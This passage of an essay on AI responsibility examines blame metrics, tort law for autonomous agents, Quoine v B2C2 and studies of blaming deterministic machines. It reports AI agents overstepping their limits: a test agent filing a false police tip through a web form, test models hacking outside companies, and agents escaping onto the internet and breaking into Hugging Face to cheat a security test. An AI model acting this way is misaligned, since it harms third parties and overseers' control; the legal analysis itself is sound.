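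John Danaher, who described the retribution gap, thinks some responsibility gaps may be welcome. The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* reports his example of doctors who had to decide which Covid-19 patients would get a ventilator. Such a choice can leave a moral stain on the doctor who makes it, even if no option was better, and letting an AI system choose could spare her that. Matthias replied that people disagree about these choices because they have different values, and that an AI system also has values, which are just harder to see. He would rather roll dice than let an AI system decide. Even if Danaher is right about ventilators, his point doesn't extend to the taxi, because a company deciding whether to test the taxi's brakes doesn't face a tragic choice.

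### Measuring blame by what someone knew

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give a mathematical definition that separates what a person caused from what she had reason to expect. They start with a degree of causal responsibility. Let *N* be the smallest number of other things that would have to be different for the outcome to depend on her act. Then

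degree of responsibility = 1 / (*N* + 1)

If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of her voters could have changed the result alone, so *N* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If she wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. Someone whose act is not a cause has a degree of 0.

A person's degree of blame is her expected degree of responsibility. It is the average of her degrees of responsibility in all the situations she considered possible before she acted, weighted by the probability she gave each one. In Chockler and Halpern's example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which. After they shoot, the marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

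Suppose a developer is about to install an update in the taxi. She thinks it will probably make no difference to whether the taxi hits someone at a certain crosswalk, but it might cause a collision by itself. It might also be one of two sufficient causes, for example if the brakes are so worn that the taxi would hit the pedestrian anyway. The collision would then depend on the update only if one other thing were different, the brakes, so her degree of responsibility would be 1/2. The table shows her probabilities and how they might have changed if she had run more tests:

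| Possible situation | Degree of responsibility | Probability without the tests | Probability with the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The update makes no difference | 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| The update alone causes the collision | 1 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| The update is one of two sufficient causes | 1/2 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Without the tests, her degree of blame is

0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.09

With the tests, it would be

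0.40 × 0 + 0.50 × 1 + 0.10 × 1/2 = 0.55

The taxi can be deterministic in both calculations, because in Chockler and Halpern's models the background conditions and the equations always give exactly one result. If the update alone causes the collision, the developer's degree of responsibility is 1, whatever she believed, and someone with complete information could have predicted the crash. The probabilities describe only what she knew, and changing them raises her blame from 0.09 to 0.55 without any change in the taxi. So a developer can have any degree of blame from 0 to 1 for a fully determined act.

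Careless use of the definition rewards ignorance. A developer who runs no tests and sincerely believes that her update is harmless gives that situation a probability of 1, so her degree of blame is 0. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor has never heard of this danger, his degree of blame is 0 by his own beliefs. But the medical literature describes it, so he should have known and checked the patient's blood pressure. His degree of blame is high if it is calculated from what he would have believed after doing so. Similarly, if the developer ought to have run the tests, her degree of blame should be 0.55, even though she never saw the results.

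The definition doesn't determine which tests she should have run, which depends on their cost, how bad a collision would be and whether she had any warning. It would also be wrong to judge her by what she believes after the taxi has hit someone. She may then be almost certain that the update caused the collision, but only the collision gave her that information.

The number is also an incomplete measure of moral blame, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had. An update with a degree of blame of 0.55 for one collision might have been the only way to prevent fifty others. The degrees also don't have to add up to 1. The pedestrian's own step into the crosswalk has a degree of responsibility of 1, because he would have been safe on the sidewalk. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) considers a refined definition of causation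 that accounts for what is normal, which could help explain why hardly anyone would call his step the cause.

If responsibility comes in degrees, gaps can be partial. *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility people bear and the amount that seems due. If a pedestrian is badly hurt and the most blameworthy person's degree of responsibility is 0.09, many people will feel that something is missing. But if the developer had run every test she owed, the degree may be low simply because the collision was mostly bad luck.

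### The false tip

In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic was clearly causally responsible, because the police would not have received the tip if the company had not sent Claude Haiku 4.5 to real webpages. How much it is to blame depends on what it knew, or should have known, before July 18.

The degree of blame also depends on how we describe the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that the model visited 10,000 random pages and had a 1 in 20,000 chance on each of sending a false report to a public body. Anthropic's degree of blame for the report from one particular page would be 0.00005. Its degree of blame for at least one false report across all the pages would be 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^10,000, or about 0.39. Nobody could have foreseen this particular report, but that does little to settle whether Anthropic should have run the test this way.

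There is good evidence that the developer could have foreseen this kind of act. Its instructions already ruled out several other risky acts, so someone had thought about how the model might affect real websites. Anyone who sends a model to random pages should expect some of them to have forms, and language models were well known to make things up. In May 2025, the technology site BGR quoted a warning about Claude Opus 4 that agents acting on incomplete information might wrongly report people for misconduct, along with a recommendation of caution in "ethically sensitive scenarios". The warning concerned users who encourage an agent to act boldly, so it doesn't match the Philadelphia test exactly, but it shows that mistaken reports were a known danger more than a year before the test.

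The precautions would also have taken little effort. Anthropic could have used saved copies of the pages or had the browser block every form. Instructing the agent not to submit forms would have been even easier, though less reliable. But a stray form was likely to do little harm, and the actual harm was almost none. Anthropic seems to deserve some blame for a careless setup, but far less than a company that sends out a taxi without testing its brakes.

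The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had hacked three outside companies earlier in the year without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed this on July 30, twelve days after the tip, so the disclosure doesn't show what the company knew when the model filled in the form. The disclosure is more relevant to the delay that angered the police. Novaknown reports that the website's notification email had gone to spam, so the only people likely to discover the tip were those with access to Anthropic's logs. By July 30 they had a strong reason to look for other unnoticed acts, and they found the tip sixty days later.

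Anthropic now lists four categories of unintended action by its models, one of which is submitting sensitive forms on real websites. If another of its models sends the police a false tip, the company won't be able to say that nobody foresaw that kind of act.

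## Legal liability for unforeseen acts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on a security test, which surprised their creators, according to *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026). Anthropic's test models had also broken into outside companies. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) says that the law would be clear if a person had done this, but that nobody can yet say who is liable when an autonomous agent does it.

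Courts have long dealt with harm that dogs, employees and faulty boilers cause without anyone's instructions, so who has to pay is less uncertain than it may seem. They use several doctrines, none of which depends on whether the agent that caused the harm could have done otherwise. The doctrines differ mainly in whether the person who pays must have been careless or able to foresee the harm.

### Risky agents without intentions

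An AI system is not a legal person under current American tort law, the law of civil wrongs. It can't be sued, be legally at fault or compensate a victim, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* Unless legislators adopt a proposal for AI personhood, a victim has to sue a human or a company. *Machines Without Principals* describes today's machines as instruments of the people and companies behind them, but suggests that fully autonomous machines may be quite different.

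Unforeseen acts cause a problem when liability depends on someone's state of mind. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a senator's crimes, and it lists three that the senator never committed. Nobody at the company knew about the list, and the chatbot arguably doesn't know or intend anything, so the senator has no one to sue.

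Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose two solutions from existing law. The first is to ascribe an intention. Courts already ascribe an intention to injure to someone who acts knowing that the act is almost certain to injure another person. Ayres and Balkin would have them presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The second is to use an objective standard, which compares what a defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. Courts would apply this standard to the people who design, maintain and use the program.

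Ayres and Balkin argue that the main reason for considering a speaker's actual state of mind is to protect human freedom. If people could go to prison for words they didn't realize were threatening, many would keep quiet. A chatbot doesn't have this fear, but its developer does, and might stop it from discussing senators at all. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts don't protect a malicious speaker just because other people want to listen. This doesn't fully answer the objection, which is about honest mistakes.

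*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) would instead let courts use a list of factors to treat an agent's conduct as intentional for specific legal purposes, without making the agent a legal person. Under either proposal, a court can avoid deciding whether AI agents really have beliefs and goals.

### Negligence

A victim who has no contract with the company will usually sue for negligence. She has to prove five things:

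- *Duty.* The company had a duty to take care not to harm people like her.
- *Breach.* It took less care than a reasonable company would have.
- *Causation.* She would not have suffered the harm without the breach.
- *Foreseeability.* A reasonable person would have anticipated harm of this kind.
- *Damage.* She suffered a loss that the law recognizes.

The Philadelphia police would probably fail on the last point, because the false tip did almost no harm.

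Foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, not its details. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 British case, workmen left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him severely. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords allowed him to recover damages because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. By the same reasoning, the taxi company can't defend itself by showing that nobody could have predicted this collision with this pedestrian.

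Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly the court describes the kind of harm. Almost anything is foreseeable if the description is "an agent damages someone's computer", but very little is if the description is "an agent breaks into Hugging Face to cheat on a test". Lawyers for the two sides will therefore argue for different descriptions.

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026) sets out how English law applies to AI. It was written on behalf of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and academics, and doesn't bind courts. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarizes its conclusions on negligence. A careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model will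 usually not be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. If courts were generous in excusing developers for insufficiently tested uses, developers could benefit from testing less.

The law firm Pinsent Masons highlights another conclusion, that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. This is nearly the opposite of Matthias's argument that manufacturers lose responsibility as machines become more independent. The lawyers' view is more convincing, because a user who can't supervise an agent has to rely on whoever built it.

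Determinism can help a victim prove causation. If the company kept good records, an expert can rerun the agent with the missing safeguard in place and see whether the harm still occurs. When several companies' carelessness contributed to an injury that no single company's carelessness would have caused alone, English courts may accept that each "materially contributed" to it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). Courts can also reduce the damages if the victim was careless, for example by following an AI system's driving route despite knowing that it was hazardous and that another route avoided the danger.

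### How much care is enough?

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand proposed a way to decide whether someone had been careless. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

If the precaution would prevent only part of the harm, only that part counts on the right-hand side.

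Suppose a company's agents perform 10 million tasks a year. They harm someone once in every 50,000 tasks, and each harm costs the victim $20,000. That makes 200 harms and an expected loss of $4 million a year. A monitoring system would prevent 75 percent of the harms, saving $3 million. The company is negligent if it omits a monitor that costs $2 million a year, but not if the monitor costs $5 million.

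The test can be applied using only the rate of harm, so it works even if nobody can predict which tasks will go wrong. But it leaves some victims without compensation. The table compares negligence with strict liability, under which the company pays for all the harm its agents cause, however careful it was. The comparison assumes the company does whatever costs it least.

| Cost of the monitor | Rule | Does the company install it? | The company pays | Victims bear |
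|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Negligence | Yes | $2 million | $1 million |
| $2 million | Strict liability | Yes | $3 million | $0 |
| $5 million | Negligence | No | $0 | $4 million |
| $5 million | Strict liability | No | $4 million | $0 |

The company makes the same decision about the monitor under both rules, but under negligence the victims bear the remaining harm. Ayres and Balkin want AI companies to bear the costs of the risks they create, which is hard to reconcile with their preference, in many cases, for standards of reasonable care.

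Suppose the company carelessly leaves out the $2 million monitor. It would have saved 150 of the 200 victims, but nobody knows which. Each victim can argue that the monitor had a 75 percent chance of saving her. Civil courts usually require only a probability above 50 percent, so all 200 might win. If the monitor would have prevented only 40 percent of the harms, all 200 might lose. Rerunning the 200 tasks with the monitor switched on could give a fairer result by identifying the victims it would have saved.

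### Defective products

In a product liability case, the court examines the product rather than the seller's conduct. Ayres and Balkin cite a standard American summary of the law, which recognizes defects in manufacturing, in design, and in instructions or warnings. A taxi with a cracked brake disc has a manufacturing defect, because it isn't what its designers intended. A language model rarely has one, since every copy normally has the same weights. The victim will usually have to argue that the design is defective. A court may decide this by comparing the design's risks with its benefits, much as it would compare the costs and benefits of the monitor.

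Ayres and Balkin would treat the chatbot that invents crimes as a defectively designed product. Its developers would have to choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test the model and update it when new problems appear. They would also have to warn users that the chatbot can be wrong, but a warning would not excuse a careless design.

Britain's Consumer Protection Act makes producers strictly liable for defective goods, but pure software probably doesn't count as goods. The pedestrian could therefore sue the taxi's manufacturer under the act, while someone whose files a software agent deleted probably couldn't. Whittaker reports that the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, intends to review this.

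The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability to keep learning after the sale. Courts can presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if a defect is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. These presumptions matter for AI agents because victims usually lack access to the developer's weights and logs.

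The directive allows a defense for some unforeseen defects, though member states may restrict it. The manufacturer has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, which is much harder than showing that a reasonable company would have missed it. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover data they use for professional purposes. Mishcon de Reya notes that the EU dropped a separate AI Liability Directive.

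### Employers and their employees

If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while working, his employer has to pay, even if it hired and trained him perfectly. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. Lavy and colleagues conclude that in English law it doesn't apply to AI agents. An employer takes on the liability of another legal person, and an AI agent has none because it isn't a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

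Victims can end up worse off when a company replaces people with AI. Suppose an employee of a security firm breaks into a stranger's network while running a test for the firm. The stranger may be able to hold the firm liable for the employee's wrong. If an AI agent does the same thing, the stranger has to prove that the firm itself was careless or rely on another legal doctrine.

Ayres and Balkin think nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, warns that companies would otherwise prefer AI because it frees them from liability as well as being cheaper. He cites a case against Air Canada, whose chatbot had promised a customer a discount. The airline lost after arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

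English law has an exception for duties that a person can't pass on to others, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. Mishcon de Reya explains that the hospital is likely to be liable if an AI system causes the harm the hospital had to prevent, even if using the system wasn't negligent.

Extending vicarious liability to agents would also require a standard for their conduct, because an employer pays only if the employee did something wrong. Courts could ask whether a careful human would have made the same mistake. The taxi would then be at fault for hitting a pedestrian whom any human driver would have seen, but not for hitting someone who jumped out from behind a truck.

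### Dangerous animals and activities

Someone who keeps a tiger has to pay if it escapes and mauls a neighbor, however good the cage was. A dog's owner is traditionally liable without fault only if she knew her dog was dangerous, though many places now have stricter rules. Animals are a useful comparison for AI agents because their owners don't choose their individual acts, and courts can hold the owners liable without deciding whether the animals have free will.

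According to Farrar, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have developed a "canine agentic framework" from medieval English animal law. They classify AI systems by how risky they are and whether anyone can answer for them:

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | "Pomeranian": New York City's chatbot that gave businesses false legal advice | "Fox": an open model that thousands of developers have modified |
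| High risk | "Pit bull": a system that drives a car or prioritizes emergency patients | "Wolf": agents that earn money and create more agents without human oversight |

OpenAI owned the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so they were more like a pit bull that had slipped its leash than a wolf, although Farrar presents the break-in as a version of the wolf scenario. A model's category can also change quickly, because the same weights may be harmless in a chatbot and dangerous in an agent with internet access.

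American courts also apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting rock. These activities are usually uncommon and very dangerous even when done with reasonable care. Using AI agents may not qualify if it becomes as common as driving. Courts have also applied this rule mostly to physical harm, which an intruding agent may not cause.

### The July intrusions under each doctrine

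Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the break-in:

| Doctrine | What Hugging Face would argue | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI tested its agents without reasonable safeguards | The best evidence is in OpenAI's records |
| Product liability | The model was defective | The harm came from a test, not from a product in a customer's hands |
| Vicarious liability | The agents were working for OpenAI | An agent isn't a legal person |
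| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Testing such agents is abnormally dangerous | The harm wasn't physical |

Negligence looks like the best basis for a claim. OpenAI could argue that nobody predicted how its agents would escape, but *Hughes v Lord Advocate* suggests that this wouldn't be enough to avoid liability. A developer that gives agents a security test should expect that they might break into something outside it. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* also notes the English statement's suggestion that developers could be liable for creating a "source of danger".

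The hard part would be showing what a reasonable laboratory would have done. If OpenAI used every safeguard that experts considered necessary at the time and the agents still escaped, Hugging Face would probably have to bear its own losses. That defense should be harder after July 2026, because laboratories now know that such escapes happen.

### Quoine v B2C2

A contract case can depend on what someone knew when two computers made a deal. The leading example is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded there using software that its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone.

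B2C2's software calculated its prices from the best orders on the exchange. If there were too few orders, it would use a fallback price Boonen had set and offer to sell ether, a cryptocurrency, for 10 bitcoin each. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its own orders on the exchange. The program had made about 98 percent of the exchange's market-making trades, which keep buy and sell offers available. It stopped placing new orders, and by April 19 few orders were left. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it. The system automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was now B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine canceled the trades the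 next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's main defense was unilateral mistake, which may invalidate a contract if one party is mistaken about an important term and the other knows it. No person on either side knew that the trades were happening, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

The four judges in the majority reasoned that because B2C2's software was deterministic, they should work backward from its output to the person who had programmed it, Boonen. They would consider what he knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They would also consider whether he or anyone running the software had learned of a mistake during that time and let it continue in order to profit.

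Boonen could not have known about this mistake in advance, but the majority did not require him to, because "programmers are not expected to be prophets". They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of this. They concluded that he did not. He had lowered the fallback price from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. His main aims were to keep the software running and protect his company if something unexpected happened. He would have had to foresee a "perfect storm" to know about the customers' mistake.

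The majority also thought that the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which is different from being mistaken about the terms of the trades. Quoine had therefore broken its contract by canceling the trades, though the court rejected B2C2's claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin in trust for it.

Judge Jonathan Mance disagreed, and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if he had known what was happening. Such a trader would clearly have thought that Quoine's system had broken down, as B2C2 did when it saw the trades the next morning and sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades. The majority considered his kind of test artificial, because the parties had chosen a system in which nobody would review a trade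 before it happened.

### Does the reasoning work for learned systems?

The majority describes deterministic software as always giving the same output for the same input and doing only what its programmer told it to do. A language model with a fixed seed can have the first property without the second. If an agent built on such a model had offered ether for 10 bitcoin, nobody would have written that price into it, and its developer's thoughts during training might reveal nothing about the price.

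Boonen's knowledge was useful evidence because he had chosen the price and could explain why; determinism alone would not have been enough. The law firm Kingsley Napley suggests that the case might have been much harder if the computer had set the price limits itself. The trial judge had expected the law to develop, especially for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose mental state should count when such a system makes a contract. The same question arises when a system has learned its behavior but repeats it perfectly, so randomness makes little difference here.

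Part of the majority's approach still works. A court can ask whether the people who trained or ran the agent knew that it tended to exploit other traders' mistakes. Test results could show that they knew, even if nobody wrote a rule telling the agent to do so. The approach would be harder to apply if the agent learned to do this on its own and nobody noticed.

If an agent's log contained the line "This price must be an error, so buy quickly," the company could still keep the profit under the majority's approach, because no human knew. Courts could avoid this result by ascribing the agent's apparent knowledge to the company, in line with Ayres and Balkin's approach, or by using Mance's test. Mance's test seems better for learned systems, because it requires neither a programmer who chose the price nor a theory of what the agent knows. SCL's *Explainable machine learning* (2020) quotes the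 UK Supreme Court as confident that judges who can identify the "governing mind" of a corporation will be able to do so for robots, but it may be easier not to look for one.

### Recent laws and rulings

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The provision was enacted through a bill, AB 316, and took effect on January 1, 2026. The office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), presents it as a way to ensure accountability as the technology changes. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

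California's ban on shifting liability to the machine is narrow because defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A self-driving taxi company can't avoid liability by arguing that the taxi, rather than the company, caused the harm, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the taxi did.

Under a 2026 Colorado law, courts divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the law applies to claims under the state's antidiscrimination law when an automated system materially influenced an important decision. The rule might cover a hiring program that rejects older applicants, but not the taxi or the July intrusions.

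How courts divide liability matters most when one company can't pay. Suppose a victim has lost $100,000, and a jury finds the developer 30 percent at fault and a bankrupt deployer 70 percent. The victim can collect $30,000 from the developer under proportionate liability, or the full $100,000 under joint and several liability.

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries in its search results. According to Schneier, Google argued that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both defenses and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". On this reasoning, it doesn't matter much that no employee wrote or expected a particular sentence, because Google chose to publish the summaries as its own.

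Schneier estimates that an error rate of about 10 percent would mean 16,000 false summaries a second. The estimate assumes every search produces a summary, so the real number is probably lower, but the scale shows why the ruling could be expensive if it stands. Most errors are harmless, but one summary falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and he is suing Google in Ontario.

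The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft of a US bill, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This would address Rossini's concern in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for developers of AI models.

### Fault or strict liability?

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne raises the central problem with fault-based liability: negligence may not be an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. A company can do everything a court would require and still injure people, who then get nothing. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving taxi didn't choose the taxi or share in its profits, so it is hard to see why he should bear the cost of its unavoidable mistakes.

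Strict liability also affects how much a company uses its agents. In the example with the $5 million monitor, the agents cause $4 million of harm in 10 million tasks, or 40 cents a task. If the company earns only 30 cents a task, strict liability gives it a reason to stop or find a safer method. Under negligence, it pays nothing for the harm, so it keeps using the agents.

Strict liability has a further advantage when an agent's behavior is hard to predict. To prove negligence, a victim usually has to identify a precaution that the company should have taken. The company knows far more about its agent than the victim or the court does, and may avoid liability because neither knows what precautions were possible. If the company has to pay whether or not it was negligent, it can't escape liability by remaining ignorant, and it gains by looking for dangers that nobody has discovered yet.

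Defenders of fault-based liability can object that strict liability may discourage safer technology. This is a better objection than the unfairness of making a careful company pay, which matters less for liability than for blame. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 people a year, 60 of them through carelessness, and self-driving taxis would injure only 70. The human drivers would pay for 60 injuries under negligence, while the taxi company would pay for all 70 under strict liability. The company would pay for more injuries despite causing fewer. Legislators could avoid this by applying strict liability to human drivers too, but that would be a much bigger reform.

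Strict liability can also fall on the wrong party. If a developer releases a model's weights and a stranger connects the model to a bank's computers, the stranger has more control over the danger than the developer. Neither rule works well when a disaster costs more than the liable company's assets and insurance can cover.

Strict liability seems better when a company runs an agent itself and the agent harms an outsider, as in the July intrusions. The company controls the test and can stop it, while the victim may not know about it. Fault-based liability is more suitable when a developer supplies a general-purpose model and customers decide how to use it. Customers can also bargain over risks in a contract, which the pedestrian and Hugging Face could not do. The SAFE AI Act's focus on third parties fits this distinction, but legislators would still have to decide who pays when a customer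 has switched off the developer's safeguards.

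## Do people excuse a machine for being deterministic?

A court can make a company pay without asking whether its machine could have done otherwise, but ordinary people may still think the question matters. *The Lesson of Bypassing*, by Rose and Nichols, notes that incompatibilists commonly present their view as the natural, commonsense one. If it is the commonsense view, people who learn that the taxi is deterministic should be less willing to blame it.

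### One way to behave, or several

Björnsson and Shepherd came close to testing this in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness* (2020). They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to imagine a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a human. Some participants read that the machine was deterministic and would do the same thing every time it received the same inputs, while others read that it was indeterministic and might do something different each time. Both groups then rated statements about the machine from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

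The main topic was consciousness. In the first study, 151 participants rated the statement that the machine was probably conscious. The average rating was 2.54 if the machine was deterministic and 4.17 if it was not. The statement mentioned conscious decisions, which might have explained the difference, but a second study, with 79 participants, left decisions out and had similar results (2.71 and 3.98).

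Björnsson and Shepherd also wrote a pair of stories about predictability. In one, the scientists who built the machine can usually predict its behavior, so they can often arrange situations to make it do what they want. In the other, they know its mechanisms just as well but can't predict or steer it. A third study gave each of 300 people one of the four stories and asked about responsibility as well. These are the average ratings:

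| Statement about the humanoids | Deterministic | Indeterministic | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are conscious | 3.08 | 3.71 | 3.56 | 3.38 |
| Their beliefs and desires explain what they do | 2.54 | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.69 |
| They deliberate and make choices | 2.33 | 4.06 | 3.59 | 4.26 |
| They know right from wrong | 2.64 | 3.41 | 3.47 | 3.62 |
| They have free will | 1.96 | 3.38 | 2.91 | 3.90 |
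| They are morally responsible for what they do | 2.23 | 3.50 | 3.27 | 3.51 |

Determinism lowered the rating for moral responsibility by more than a point, so people seem to treat it as an excuse. But even the indeterministic machine scored below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so most of the reluctance to hold these machines responsible must come from something else.

The deterministic story may also have made the excuse too easy to accept, because it included the claim that with given inputs there was "only one way the humanoid could behave". Many compatibilists would dispute this.

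Unpredictability raised the free will rating by a full point but barely changed the responsibility rating. People may find an unpredictable machine freer without finding it more blameworthy, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect on responsibility. Given the spread of the answers, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a drop of 0.35 points and a rise of 0.83. The two stories also differed in whether the scientists could steer the machine, which may be what affected the free will ratings.

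### What the mediation analysis adds

Björnsson and Shepherd wanted to know why determinism affects judgments about consciousness. People might infer directly that a deterministic machine isn't conscious, or they might first infer that it lacks free will and conclude from this that it isn't conscious. Björnsson and Shepherd compared these chains of causes with a mediation analysis, scoring each on how well it fit the pattern of answers, with a penalty for complexity.

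The scores favored chains in which determinism affects judgments of consciousness only through other judgments, probably about free will, choice or moral knowledge. But the best chain without a direct effect beat the best chain with one by only about 2.5 points, and under the study's convention a difference is strong only above 6.

They caution that the analysis assumes no important factor is missing, and that their search through a huge number of possible chains may have overlooked the best one. They also note that participants may have found the statements hard to understand, and that the answers were so closely related that they may reflect only a general impression of how much of an agent the machine was. This last possibility seems the most serious, because the small differences between the answers would then be noise, and the order of the chain would mean little. It would not affect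 the simpler finding that determinism lowered nearly every rating.

### Machines that feel

An earlier paper, *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility* (Shepherd, 2014), describes a study in which 179 people read about Sal, a humanoid machine that finds a man's wallet and either steals or returns it. Sal behaves just like a human being in every version, but some participants read that he is conscious and others that he feels nothing. Participants' average agreement that Sal acted of his own free will was 4.98 out of 6 when he was conscious and 2.97 when he was not. Ratings for moral responsibility and blame followed the same pattern. In a previous experiment by Shepherd that varied both consciousness and determinism, consciousness had the larger effect on judgments of free will.

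In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall found a weaker effect among 278 students at Georgia State University. The students ascribed slightly more free will to robots described as conscious, a difference of borderline statistical significance, but not significantly more moral responsibility. The results may differ from Shepherd's because Shepherd asked about one theft, while Nahmias and his co-authors asked about robots in general, including whether the robots or their programmers deserve blame.

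Emotions seemed to account for the effect on free will. Students who thought the robots could feel things such as happiness or guilt also tended to think the robots had free will, while believing that they could enjoy music or smell food made no further difference. Nahmias and his co-authors suggest that people see an agent as free only if things can matter to it. Véliz similarly holds that a being without feelings can't value anything, though people could share this view and still be wrong.

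The researchers also varied whether the robots learned from experience or came with all their knowledge programmed in. This had no detectable effect, either here or in another study with 324 students. That is surprising if people excuse machines because programmers decided their behavior in advance. Perhaps participants assume that every robot just follows its program, whatever the story says. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) had a similar problem when they could not change how autonomous an AI system seemed. Across their three studies, with 1,153 participants, blame for the machine depended mostly on whether a participant thought it made sense to blame machines at all.

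### Choice, knowledge and the soul

Some people might excuse machines because they think free will requires a soul. Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle tested this in two experiments that Brown University described in 2014. In the first, 197 people each read about one character who broke seven rules of varying seriousness. The character was an ordinary human, a human whose thoughts could not control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an artificial intelligence in a human body, or an advanced robot.

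Participants blamed the ordinary human and the cyborg most, although they generally thought the cyborg had no soul. They blamed the robot and the human without self-control least, although most thought this human had a soul. The best predictors of blame were whether the character could choose intentionally and whether it was free from other people's control.

In the second experiment, 124 people were told explicitly which characters had a soul and which could choose. Although 68 percent of them said they believed in souls, whether a character had one had only a small effect on their judgments of free will and none on blame.

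These experiments did not vary determinism, but they suggest how it might work as an excuse. In Björnsson and Shepherd's third study, determinism lowered the rating for deliberation and choice more than any other rating. People who hear that a machine is deterministic may conclude that it doesn't choose, and excuse it for that reason. If so, someone who accepts McCarthy's or List's account of how a deterministic machine can choose might stop excusing the machine.

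People will blame a robot for a specific wrong if they think it knew what it was doing. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 people a story about Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, another company, or a robot that could make its own decisions. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether anyone became ill.

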